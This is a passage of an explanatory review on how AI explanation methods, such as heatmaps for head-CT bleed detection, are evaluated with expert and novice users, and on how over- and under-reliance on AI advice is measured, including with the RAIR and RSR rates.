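# Evaluating AI explanation methods with experts and novices in realistic work

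## What is an explanation method, and what does it mean to test it with its users?

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they have learned as millions of numerical weights. Engineers can inspect every weight, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone why the system gave an output. An explanation method is a procedure that produces something easier to read, called an explanation. An explanation appears with the AI's output and indicates why the system gave that output or what supports it.

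Developers usually justify explanations by saying that they help users, such as doctors, fraud analysts or tutors, accept an AI's output when it is right and catch its mistakes. Testing that claim requires studying users, which most research doesn't do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much wider literature by keyword and found that 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) tested explanations with people. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and used phrases like "user evaluation" and "human experiment"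 but not "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold correction would only raise it to 7%.

### One flagged scan, six kinds of explanation

Commercial software already flags emergency department head CT scans for a possible intracranial haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull, and a doctor has to decide whether the patient has one. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool, qER, with British hospital staff. qER lists the abnormalities it has detected and shows the relevant slices of the scan with an overlay on each suspicious area.

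The most common kind of explanation for images is feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. On a scan, this is usually a heatmap. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) explains the main techniques to radiologists. Grad-CAM works backwards from the answer "bleed" to one of the network's last layers and estimates how much each region of the image contributed. LIME hides patches of the image in many combinations, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP assigns each input a share of the prediction, which suits tables of measurements such as age or blood pressure. The qER overlay resembles a heatmap, but it outlines the area the software has classed as abnormal so that the doctor knows where to look, and doesn't show what led the software to flag it.

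Another approach is to show similar past cases. In *Explainable, Radiologist Mimicking, Deep-Learning for Detection of Acute Intracranial Haemorrhage*, Lee, Yune and colleagues describe a system that detects bleeding in the brain and produces heatmaps. They thought the heatmaps "do not fully explain" the system's decisions, so they added training images that shared features with the new scan. In *New algorithm overcomes imaging AI challenges*, one of the developers told AuntMinnie that clinicians could confirm or reject the prediction by comparing the scan with cases that experts had confirmed.

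A rule-based explanation states a condition, for example that the software flags any region above a certain brightness and volume. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, noted that researchers often simply declare rule lists and similar models interpretable and then optimise them. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the answer, such as the same slice with the bright patch dimmed just enough for the flag to disappear.

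Language models can give written reasons for their answers, such as that a crescent-shaped bright area along the inside of the skull suggests a subdural bleed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses in several formats, including a ranked list of five candidates with a justification for each and a step-by-step argument from the symptoms and images. An answer can also cite sources, such as a passage from a guideline or from the patient's earlier report. The doctor can check the answer against these sources, but the system may not have used them to reach it.

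### Faithful, understandable, useful

An explanation can be good in several ways. It is faithful if it matches how the system arrived at its output, understandable if the reader grasps it correctly, and useful if it improves what the reader then does. It can have any one of these qualities without the others.

If the heatmap highlights the bleed, the doctor understands it at once and it looks right. Aktas and colleagues call this plausibility, and warn that it does not prove faithfulness. They cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who progressively randomised the weights of trained networks and found that several popular heatmap methods still produced similar pictures. A picture that barely changes when experimenters destroy what the model has learned cannot be showing what the model has learned. Researchers still infer faithfulness from plausibility. *An Explainable Multi-Model Ensemble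 for Brain Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* (2026) presents heatmaps that match the typical anatomy of each type of bleed and takes them to "confirm" that the model relies on medically meaningful features. The heatmaps are compatible with that conclusion but do not confirm it.

Faithful explanations can also be unhelpful. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic for the flagged scan would be faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone in an emergency department. Less extreme cases come from shortcut learning. For example, some networks that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have relied on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. A faithful heatmap would mark the drain, which might well puzzle a doctor who had never heard of shortcut learning.

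An explanation's usefulness is distinct from its faithfulness and clarity. Calcium deposits in the brain are a known source of false alarms in bleed detection. If the software has mistaken one for blood, a heatmap can mark the deposit faithfully and clearly. An experienced radiologist recognises the calcium and dismisses the flag, while a junior doctor sees a bright spot exactly where the heatmap is warmest and accepts it. An overlay can also be useful whether or not it reflects the network's computation, if it draws the doctor's eye to a small bleed they had overlooked. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) points to a growing number of studies in which doctors and teachers could not act on the explanations they got, which is a different problem from not understanding them.

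### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal score as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* gives an example in which neuroradiologists marked the centres of haemorrhages, and 78% of those points overlapped the system's heatmaps. A score like this is easy to compute and repeat, but it measures only location, not whether the heatmaps are faithful or whether a doctor would diagnose any better with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests most appropriate for types of model that experiments with people had already validated, but they also allowed them for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical.

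Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations or work out what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the AI's output, whether or not that output is right. For example, crowd workers with no medical training could look at heatmaps of head scans and guess which scans the software flagged. This approach allows large samples and suits general questions, such as which format people grasp fastest under time pressure. But the task is a proxy for the real decision, and later researchers have questioned how well success on the task predicts success in that decision.

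Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the task they would really do. For the flagged scan, doctors would diagnose bleeds. The same experts may do a shortened or partial version of the task, and researchers measure how well they do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted studies to use a demanding baseline that few include, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. Their general rule was that the evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who claim that their heatmaps help doctors find bleeds should test them with doctors looking for bleeds.

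A study with human participants may still not test an explanation method with its intended users. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user evaluations and found that 29 focused on domain experts, 33 on general users and 17 on a mix of technical and non-technical people. Suh and colleagues came across many studies that used college students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors, and others that relied on two or three experts.

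The argument for application-grounded evaluation is that an explanation's usefulness depends on who uses it and in what conditions. A faithfulness score depends only on the explanation and the model, so it stays the same whoever is reading. But a gain in correct diagnoses also depends on which bleeds the doctor would miss unaided, where the AI tends to make mistakes, and how much time there is. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) make much the same point in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, writing that success depends on the user, the context, the AI model and the explanation.

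The qER trial suggests that how much a tool helps depends on who is using it. Novak and colleagues had 30 staff read the same 150 scans, first unaided and later with the tool. Emergency doctors' sensitivity, the share of critically abnormal scans they caught, rose from 81% to 88%. General radiologists showed no significant change on that measure, though they did improve on bleeds. Because the trial compared the whole tool with no tool, these gains can't be attributed to the overlay in particular.

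### Expert in what?

Studies often divide participants into experts and novices, but "expert" can mean at least three things. Task expertise is skill at the decision itself, here reading head CTs. AI expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work. Familiarity with a particular tool comes from using it and seeing where it errs. A consultant radiologist may have decades of experience reading scans and not know that a heatmap can look much the same after the network's weights are randomised. The engineer who built the detector may be unable to tell blood from calcium. A radiographer who has used the tool daily for a year may know little about neural networks but still recognise its common false alarms.

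Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, objected to ranking users on a single scale from novice to expert. They distinguished formal knowledge, the kind in textbooks, from instrumental knowledge of how to apply it with tools and personal knowledge from lived experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject domain or the wider setting. The scheme also accounts for knowledge that carries over from one setting to another. For example, doctors who have worked with other imperfect clinical technologies already expect a model to make mistakes.

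These differences plausibly change what an explanation can do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that people with more domain knowledge rely less on explanations of single outputs, because they can often judge the raw data themselves. They are more interested in how the model works overall. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers wanted different support depending on whether they were verifying a judgement, reasoning through uncertainty or still learning how to decide. One healthcare worker recalled that the tools available during her training were too opaque to learn from, so she developed her own judgement first and learned the tools afterwards.

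### What the explanation is for

Suresh and colleagues list purposes for explanations besides deciding a case, including debugging a model, checking that it complies with standards, justifying a decision to others and contesting one. A single heatmap might serve several of these purposes, but success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

For the doctor with the flagged scan, the test is whether the explanation improves the diagnosis. For an engineer debugging the detector, the test is whether the explanation helps them find the fault and fix it, which a researcher can check by planting a fault. An auditor wants to know whether the model relies on something it should not. A patient sent home after a missed bleed needs grounds to challenge the decision, so the test would be whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions more often than right ones.

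Auditors and doctors can need very different things from an explanation. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a brain MRI that a classifier has labelled free of tumour. The method finds the most similar image labelled "tumour", extracts the pixel values that were enough to produce that label, and shifts a small patch of the original towards those values until the classification flips. The result need not look like a real tumour. An auditor wants to know whether a small, medically meaningless change is enough to produce a diagnosis, but a doctor deciding about a patient could easily be misled by such a change.

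People who work with explanations seem to recognise the difference. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 explainability experts and 32 crowd workers to rate criteria for different purposes on a five-point scale. Completeness, meaning the explanation covers everything the AI uses, averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. The survey collected opinions about what would matter and did not test any explanations in use.

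### Why correct and incorrect advice need separate scores

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 59% named enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations. But more trust in an AI's advice is an improvement only if the advice is correct, meaning that it matches the reference answer for the case. In the qER trial, two neuroradiologists provided the reference answers, and a third settled disagreements. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and following incorrect advice is over-reliance.

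The table uses invented numbers for 100 scans. The yes-or-no question is whether a scan shows a bleed, and the AI answers correctly for 80 of the scans. The explanation raises agreement with the AI from 70% to 80% in both rows.

| AI's advice | Scans | Followed without explanation | Followed with explanation | Effect of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 56 | 64 | 8 more right diagnoses (less under-reliance) |
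| Incorrect | 20 | 14 | 16 | 2 more wrong diagnoses (more over-reliance) |

Overall, the doctors go from 62 right answers to 68. If the AI had been right on only 50 scans, the same rise in agreement would have produced five more right answers and five more wrong ones. Even the net gain of six could do more harm than good if the two new errors were missed bleeds.

Something like this happened in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students well, with advice from GPT-4 models. Written reasons reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance, with no significant effect on performance. The qER results may reflect a similar trade-off. Across all readers, sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while specificity, the share of scans without a critical abnormality that readers correctly cleared, fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. We would expect this if readers accepted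 more of the AI's flags, both correct and incorrect, although sensitivity and specificity divide scans by the patient's condition, not by whether the AI was right. Finer measures, RAIR and RSR, also account for what the person thought before seeing the advice.

Under-reliance on AI can do more harm than over-reliance, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeds on the same 50 head CTs without AI, with AI advice, and with advice plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed their diagnoses more than following incorrect advice. The balance would presumably shift with a less accurate AI, because its users would have less correct advice to reject.

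## Do simpler tests predict whether an explanation helps in a real decision?

Experiments with doctors, like Gaube and colleagues' study of head scans, are slow and expensive, so most people who develop explanation methods use cheaper tests. They compute a score for how faithful the explanation is, ask people to predict the AI's output (forward simulation), or ask people whether they trust the system and like the explanation. These tests tell us about decisions only if explanations that do well on them also help people decide better.

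### Automatic scores

Most faithfulness scores work by damaging the input. Suppose the bleed detector gives a scan a score of 0.9 for "bleed" and a heatmap ranks each patch of the scan by importance. A program blanks out the patches one by one, starting with the most important, and records the detector's score after each step. If the score drops sharply after a few patches, the heatmap probably shows what the detector was using. The Deletion score, one of the most common, sums up this decline in a single number.

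When patches are blanked out, the score may fall just because a scan full of grey squares looks like nothing in the detector's training data. Some researchers retrain the model between steps to avoid this. Colin, Fel and colleagues noted in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) that these tests also favour explanation methods that internally use the same filler as the test. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that researchers calculated such scores in inconsistent ways, and that the scores could be so unreliable for individual heatmaps that rankings of methods were untrustworthy.

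Other scores compare the heatmap with a human annotation. In the pointing game, a heatmap gets a point if its hottest spot falls inside the box a person drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the heatmap and the box by the total area they cover. Both scores work only if the model uses the same evidence as the annotator. A faithful heatmap that exposed the chest-drain shortcut would therefore get a low score.

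Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared these localisation scores with people's accuracy in a decision. They showed 320 lay people photographs with an AI's label and confidence, gave some participants a heatmap as well, and asked whether the label was right. The highest correlation between a localisation score and people's accuracy was 0.22, and several were around zero. They calculated the correlations only for images that the AI had labelled correctly, so the result applies to accepting correct advice and not to catching mistakes.

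Nguyen and colleagues also tried a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and ignores the classifier. On photographs of everyday things, people who saw it were right 72.1% of the time, against 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no explanation. People who saw three similar training images were right 76.1% of the time, though on dog breeds these images made people less accurate. Localisation scores can't assess similar images, because there is no heatmap to compare with the box.

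Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment on faithfulness, with 1,150 online participants, of whom 723 passed the screening. Participants studied a classifier's answers to 15 images, in three batches of five, and most groups also saw heatmaps. After each batch, they predicted the classifier's answers to seven new images without heatmaps. Each group's utility score was its accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a score of 1 meant no benefit.

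In the first of three scenarios, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and Grad-CAM scored 1.34. By the last batch, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, against 63% for people who had trained without heatmaps. In the second scenario, with leaves from two plant families, the best methods scored 1.13. In the third, the classifier often confused two species of fox, and none of the six methods helped.

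The Deletion score's relationship with utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Six methods per scenario are too few to establish that faithfulness does harm, but a strong positive relationship should have been visible. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. For example, a heatmap might correctly mark a fox's ears without showing which feature of the ears matters. However, utility here meant helping people predict the classifier's output, so the experiment compared two simple tests and did not involve a real decision.

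Researchers have since found similar problems with scores for counterfactual explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations and compared the ratings with seven automatic scores, such as how many features the explanation changes. Only one score correlated noticeably with overall ratings (r = 0.31). Several scores correlated negatively with the ratings for a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms, while most correlations were positive for a classifier of obesity levels. Liedeker and colleagues think people wanted small changes for the mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity.

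Most of the statistical models that combined several scores to predict ratings did worse than guessing the average rating. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out a modest relationship between the scores and the ratings.

### Predicting the AI's output

Forward simulation is meant to measure understanding. If people know how a system works, they should be able to predict what it will do, including when it will be wrong. Researchers usually calculate the share of predictions that match the AI's output.

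Measuring how well people predict an AI's output is simple with two possible outputs but gets harder with more. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict an AI's next move in a board game with 36 squares. Random guessing on an empty board is right about 3% of the time, and nearly everyone may score so low that a helpful explanation appears useless. The researchers proposed giving partial credit based on how highly the AI rated the square the person picked.

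An explanation can also reveal the answer. If the bleed detector's written reason mentions "the haemorrhage on the left", a reader can predict that the detector flagged the scan without learning anything about how it works. Colin and colleagues avoided this by hiding the explanations during the test.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) used forward simulation to test whether more faithful explanations produce better understanding. Earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or compared methods that also differed in appearance. Baer and colleagues instead set the correctness of the explanations themselves. They generated wavy lines, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI labelled a line class A if it hid a peak and class B if it hid a valley. A heatmap marked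 where the feature was, but people had to look at the line to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true location, and assigned each of 200 participants to one level. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

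| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Correct predictions | Difference from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 points (inconclusive) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 points |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 points |

The drop from 100% to 70% clearly mattered. The further drop to 55% made little difference, and the data ruled out an additional loss of 10 points or more. The result for 85% is compatible with anything from a loss of almost 15 points to a slight gain, so we don't know whether small errors in a heatmap do any harm.

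The averages hide large differences between people. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Of the 23 successful people, only 12 could describe the rule that the AI used. Correct explanations seem to have made it possible to learn the AI's behaviour, but many people still didn't learn it.

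The study had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the worse heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. We also can't convert the percentages into Deletion scores for real methods. The participants had no decision to make, so Baer and colleagues could only test whether faithfulness improves prediction. An earlier experiment had examined whether better prediction leads to better decisions.

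### The food experiment

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same materials for a forward-simulation task and a real decision. Participants saw 24 pictures of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates.

The AI gave two types of explanation. The example-based type showed four plates with known fat content that the AI had classed as similar. The rule-based type listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised and used to work out the fat content. Both could reveal a mistake. In one case, the four plates showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

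In the proxy task, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed results from 183, who each saw 12 plates with each type of explanation. In the real task, people judged the fat content themselves. The analysis included 102 people, of whom 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations, again with 12 plates for each type.

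| Task | Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predict the AI | Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Predict the AI | Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predict the AI | People who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Judge the fat content | Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
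| Judge the fat content | Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judge the fat content | Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judge the fat content | People who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task did not reveal the most important difference between the two types of explanation. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with either type, but when they made the decisions themselves, examples helped them catch many more of the AI's mistakes than ingredient lists did. Because the question was yes or no, any wrong answer given when the AI was wrong matched the AI's, so over-reliance was 37% with examples and 52% with ingredient lists. The AI was wrong on only six of the 24 plates, so this gap barely affected overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two types.

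People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the examples more, while people who made the decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. A designer who followed the decision-makers' preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though decision-makers missed more of the AI's errors when using them.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the results. People must study the explanation to predict what the AI will decide, and participants in this proxy task found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding. But someone judging a plate can skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

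In a smaller study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which matches the results of the proxy task but not those of the online version of the same decision. Talking may have made people engage with explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. But graduate students may simply have different preferences from online workers, and 11 people are too few to tell.

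Overall, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with explanations as well. The paper does not split the recommendation-only result by whether the AI was right, so we can't tell whether examples reduced over-reliance, ingredient lists increased it, or both. The researchers repeated the two online experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. But the task was low-stakes, participants were bad at it, and the experiments tested only two types of explanation. They show that forward simulation can miss an important difference, but they don't show that it usually does.

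### Asking people what they think

Ratings are easy to collect. In the food experiment, people rated statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Other questionnaires cover whether an explanation is satisfying, complete or easy to understand. Suh and colleagues found that in many evaluations, participants only said whether they thought the system was explainable, or chose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one.

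Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that an explanation can persuade users that they understand a system when they don't. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

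Baer and colleagues also found a mismatch between how well people thought they understood an AI and how well they could predict it. With heatmaps that were 55% correct, people predicted the AI barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were perfect. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with how well people predicted the AI (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were perfect, but in most cases hardly at all when they were worse. The ratings were therefore least informative for bad explanations, which are the ones developers most need to detect.

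Ratings still have some value. People may not use a tool they dislike, and a company may reasonably care about satisfaction for its own sake. Researchers can also use ratings to detect overconfidence if they measure performance too.

### When a cheap test is enough

The main argument for simpler tests is practical. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments cost a lot and could slow the field down. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one of their scenarios at about $50, while an automatic score needs no participants. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), practitioners repeatedly said that they used automatic metrics because their datasets were large. One wanted to see the distribution of scores for a million explanations, which is more than any user study could cover.

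Sokol and Vogt argue for testing the parts of an explanation system separately. They want mainly automatic tests for parts such as the algorithm that works out which features mattered, and user studies for the interface that presents them. This would help researchers locate a fault. If doctors do no better with a heatmap, a user study alone can't show whether the heatmap was wrong or the doctors misread it. But researchers still have to decide which qualities the automatic tests should score highly. Liedeker and colleagues' results suggest that the answer varies from one dataset to another and that finding it requires testing with people.

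In 2025 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer-science seminar centre in Germany, to work on shared ways of evaluating explanations. According to Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, participants thought developers should check that an explanation reflects the model before they test it with users. The 2026 heatmap experiment supports using this check to discard bad methods, since nobody did well when the heatmap missed 30% of the relevant region. It gives much less support for using the check to choose among methods with similar scores. A strict check could also reject an overlay that doesn't reflect the model but still helps doctors find bleeds.

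For some purposes, predicting a model's behaviour is close to the real task. An auditor may need to know how a model will behave on untried cases, and the supervisor of a self-driving car needs to anticipate when it will hit a traffic cone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Stumpf and colleagues list actual understanding and fidelity among the most important criteria for auditing, and consider joint human-AI performance irrelevant there. For a decision about a patient, they make the prediction task optional. Even an auditor may need more than good predictions, because almost half of the people who predicted best in the heatmap experiment could not name the rule.

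Baer and colleagues argue more broadly that explanations should at least pass a forward simulation test. If an explanation can't help people predict the AI's output in a simple, controlled setting, they consider it unlikely to improve real decisions. This is plausible when users have to learn how the system behaves, but less convincing when they already have its answer and only want to check it. For example, a doctor can use a cited passage from an earlier report to reject the software's wrong diagnosis without being able to predict its next one.

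### Checking a cheap test against the real decision

*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposed a way to validate automatic scores. Researchers would show people heatmaps from several methods, rank the methods by how accurately people predicted the model's output, and check which automatic score gave the same ranking. The same procedure would work with a real decision instead of a prediction. The intended users would decide cases with each type of explanation and with none. Researchers would then compare rankings separately for correct and incorrect advice, because a ranking by overall accuracy would have missed the main difference in the food experiment.

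The comparison needs more than two or three methods, because with only two, a score with no predictive value would still pick the better one half the time. It should also include new cases and methods, because a score that works for predictions about mushrooms may fail for predictions about obesity levels. Another option is to vary one property of the explanation in steps, as Baer and colleagues did, but have people make real decisions. That would show how much faithfulness helps them. Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models could stand in for the participants.

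Such results are hard to combine without common measures. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications, with many overlapping or inconsistent terms. Another participant, Nava Tintarev, noted that researchers had replicated few studies. The seminar produced a list of criteria and some sample designs, but no agreed standard.

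One of those designs would allow a direct check of forward simulation. Nurses would choose which of ten patients should get the only free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with a ranking from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Some would see only the ranking, and others would also see one of two types of explanation. Researchers would score their choices separately for correct and incorrect rankings. Afterwards, the nurses could try to predict the AI's rankings for new patients. Stumpf and colleagues include this prediction task as an optional measure of understanding, but it would also show whether the nurses who predict the AI best also notice when it picks the wrong patient.

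## How is reliance measured when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

The proposed experiment with nurses would collect two answers from each nurse, one before the AI's ranking appears and one after. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. If a study records only the final answer, researchers cannot tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI took its advice or already thought the same. A first answer separates these cases. Researchers can also mark the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer as right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns for each decision.

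### The eight patterns

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all three for 736 decisions by 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. CORA, a system in which a language model works from extracts of guidelines and a textbook, answered the same questions. After each of their own answers, the physicians saw CORA's answer and the extracts it cited, rated whether each extract supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The published totals are enough to work out how many decisions fell into each pattern.

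| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Decisions | Name if only the final answer counts | Name if the first answer counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
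| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Over-reliance | Left out |

The older way of counting, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the traditional view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ignores the person's first answer. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and 61 of those ended in a wrong answer, so over-reliance was 66%. It was right in 644 decisions, and 67 of those ended in a wrong answer, so under-reliance was 10%.

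Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) objected in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this method can't separate the effect of the advice from what the person would have decided anyway. In 44 of the 61 cases of over-reliance, the physician was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the four patterns in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. When the AI confirms someone's first answer, keeping that answer doesn't show whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and changing it means they relied on neither.

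That leaves the cases in which exactly one of the two was right, and Schemmer and colleagues use them to define two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

RAIR = cases where the person adopted the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

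RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

For the physicians, RAIR was 64.3% (110/171) and RSR was 64.6% (31/48). Under-reliance in this narrower sense is 100% minus RAIR, or 35.7%, and over-reliance is 100% minus RSR, or 35.4%. The traditional count made over-reliance look more than six times as common as under-reliance in the same 736 decisions.

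Both counts are valid. The traditional one gives the risk that incorrect advice ends in a wrong answer, which matters to a hospital, while RSR concerns the risk that incorrect advice leads a person to abandon a right answer, which matters more to someone judging an explanation. So two studies that report "over-reliance" may have measured different things. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 reported over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. They also describe a third scheme, in which a person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance".

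### Where the physicians' gain came from

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, or from 521 right answers to 608. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 87. CORA's advice was incorrect in 17 of these 23 reversals. In the other six, the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer, and the physician then changed it. A confusing extract or a misclick could have caused these six reversals. They fall outside RSR, so the two rates don't account for every change.

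People sometimes correct their own mistakes when they look at a question again, even without advice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this from CORA's effect. The pattern counts suggest that self-correction had only a small effect. In 44 decisions, CORA was wrong and so was the physician at first, and none of these ended in a right answer. If a second look were enough to fix many mistakes, some of them should have. This is only weak evidence, because those questions were probably harder and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged physicians from reconsidering.

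Physicians' reliance on CORA seems to have depended heavily on its citations. When they judged that at least one extract supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (77%), compared with 17 of 50 (34%) when they judged that none did. When the advice was incorrect, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought an extract supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if they thought none did.

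The study can't establish that a convincing citation makes doctors give up right answers, because supportive and unsupportive citations weren't assigned at random. The physicians rated the extracts after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been readier to see support for it. The groups with incorrect advice were also very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Every physician saw citations, so we don't know how they would have responded to CORA's answer without them.

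It was reasonable for the physicians to take apparent support seriously. In 144 cases, an extract seemed to support CORA and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them. Apparent support was a useful but imperfect sign of correctness, and the physicians relied on it both when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

### When a higher RAIR is worth a lower RSR

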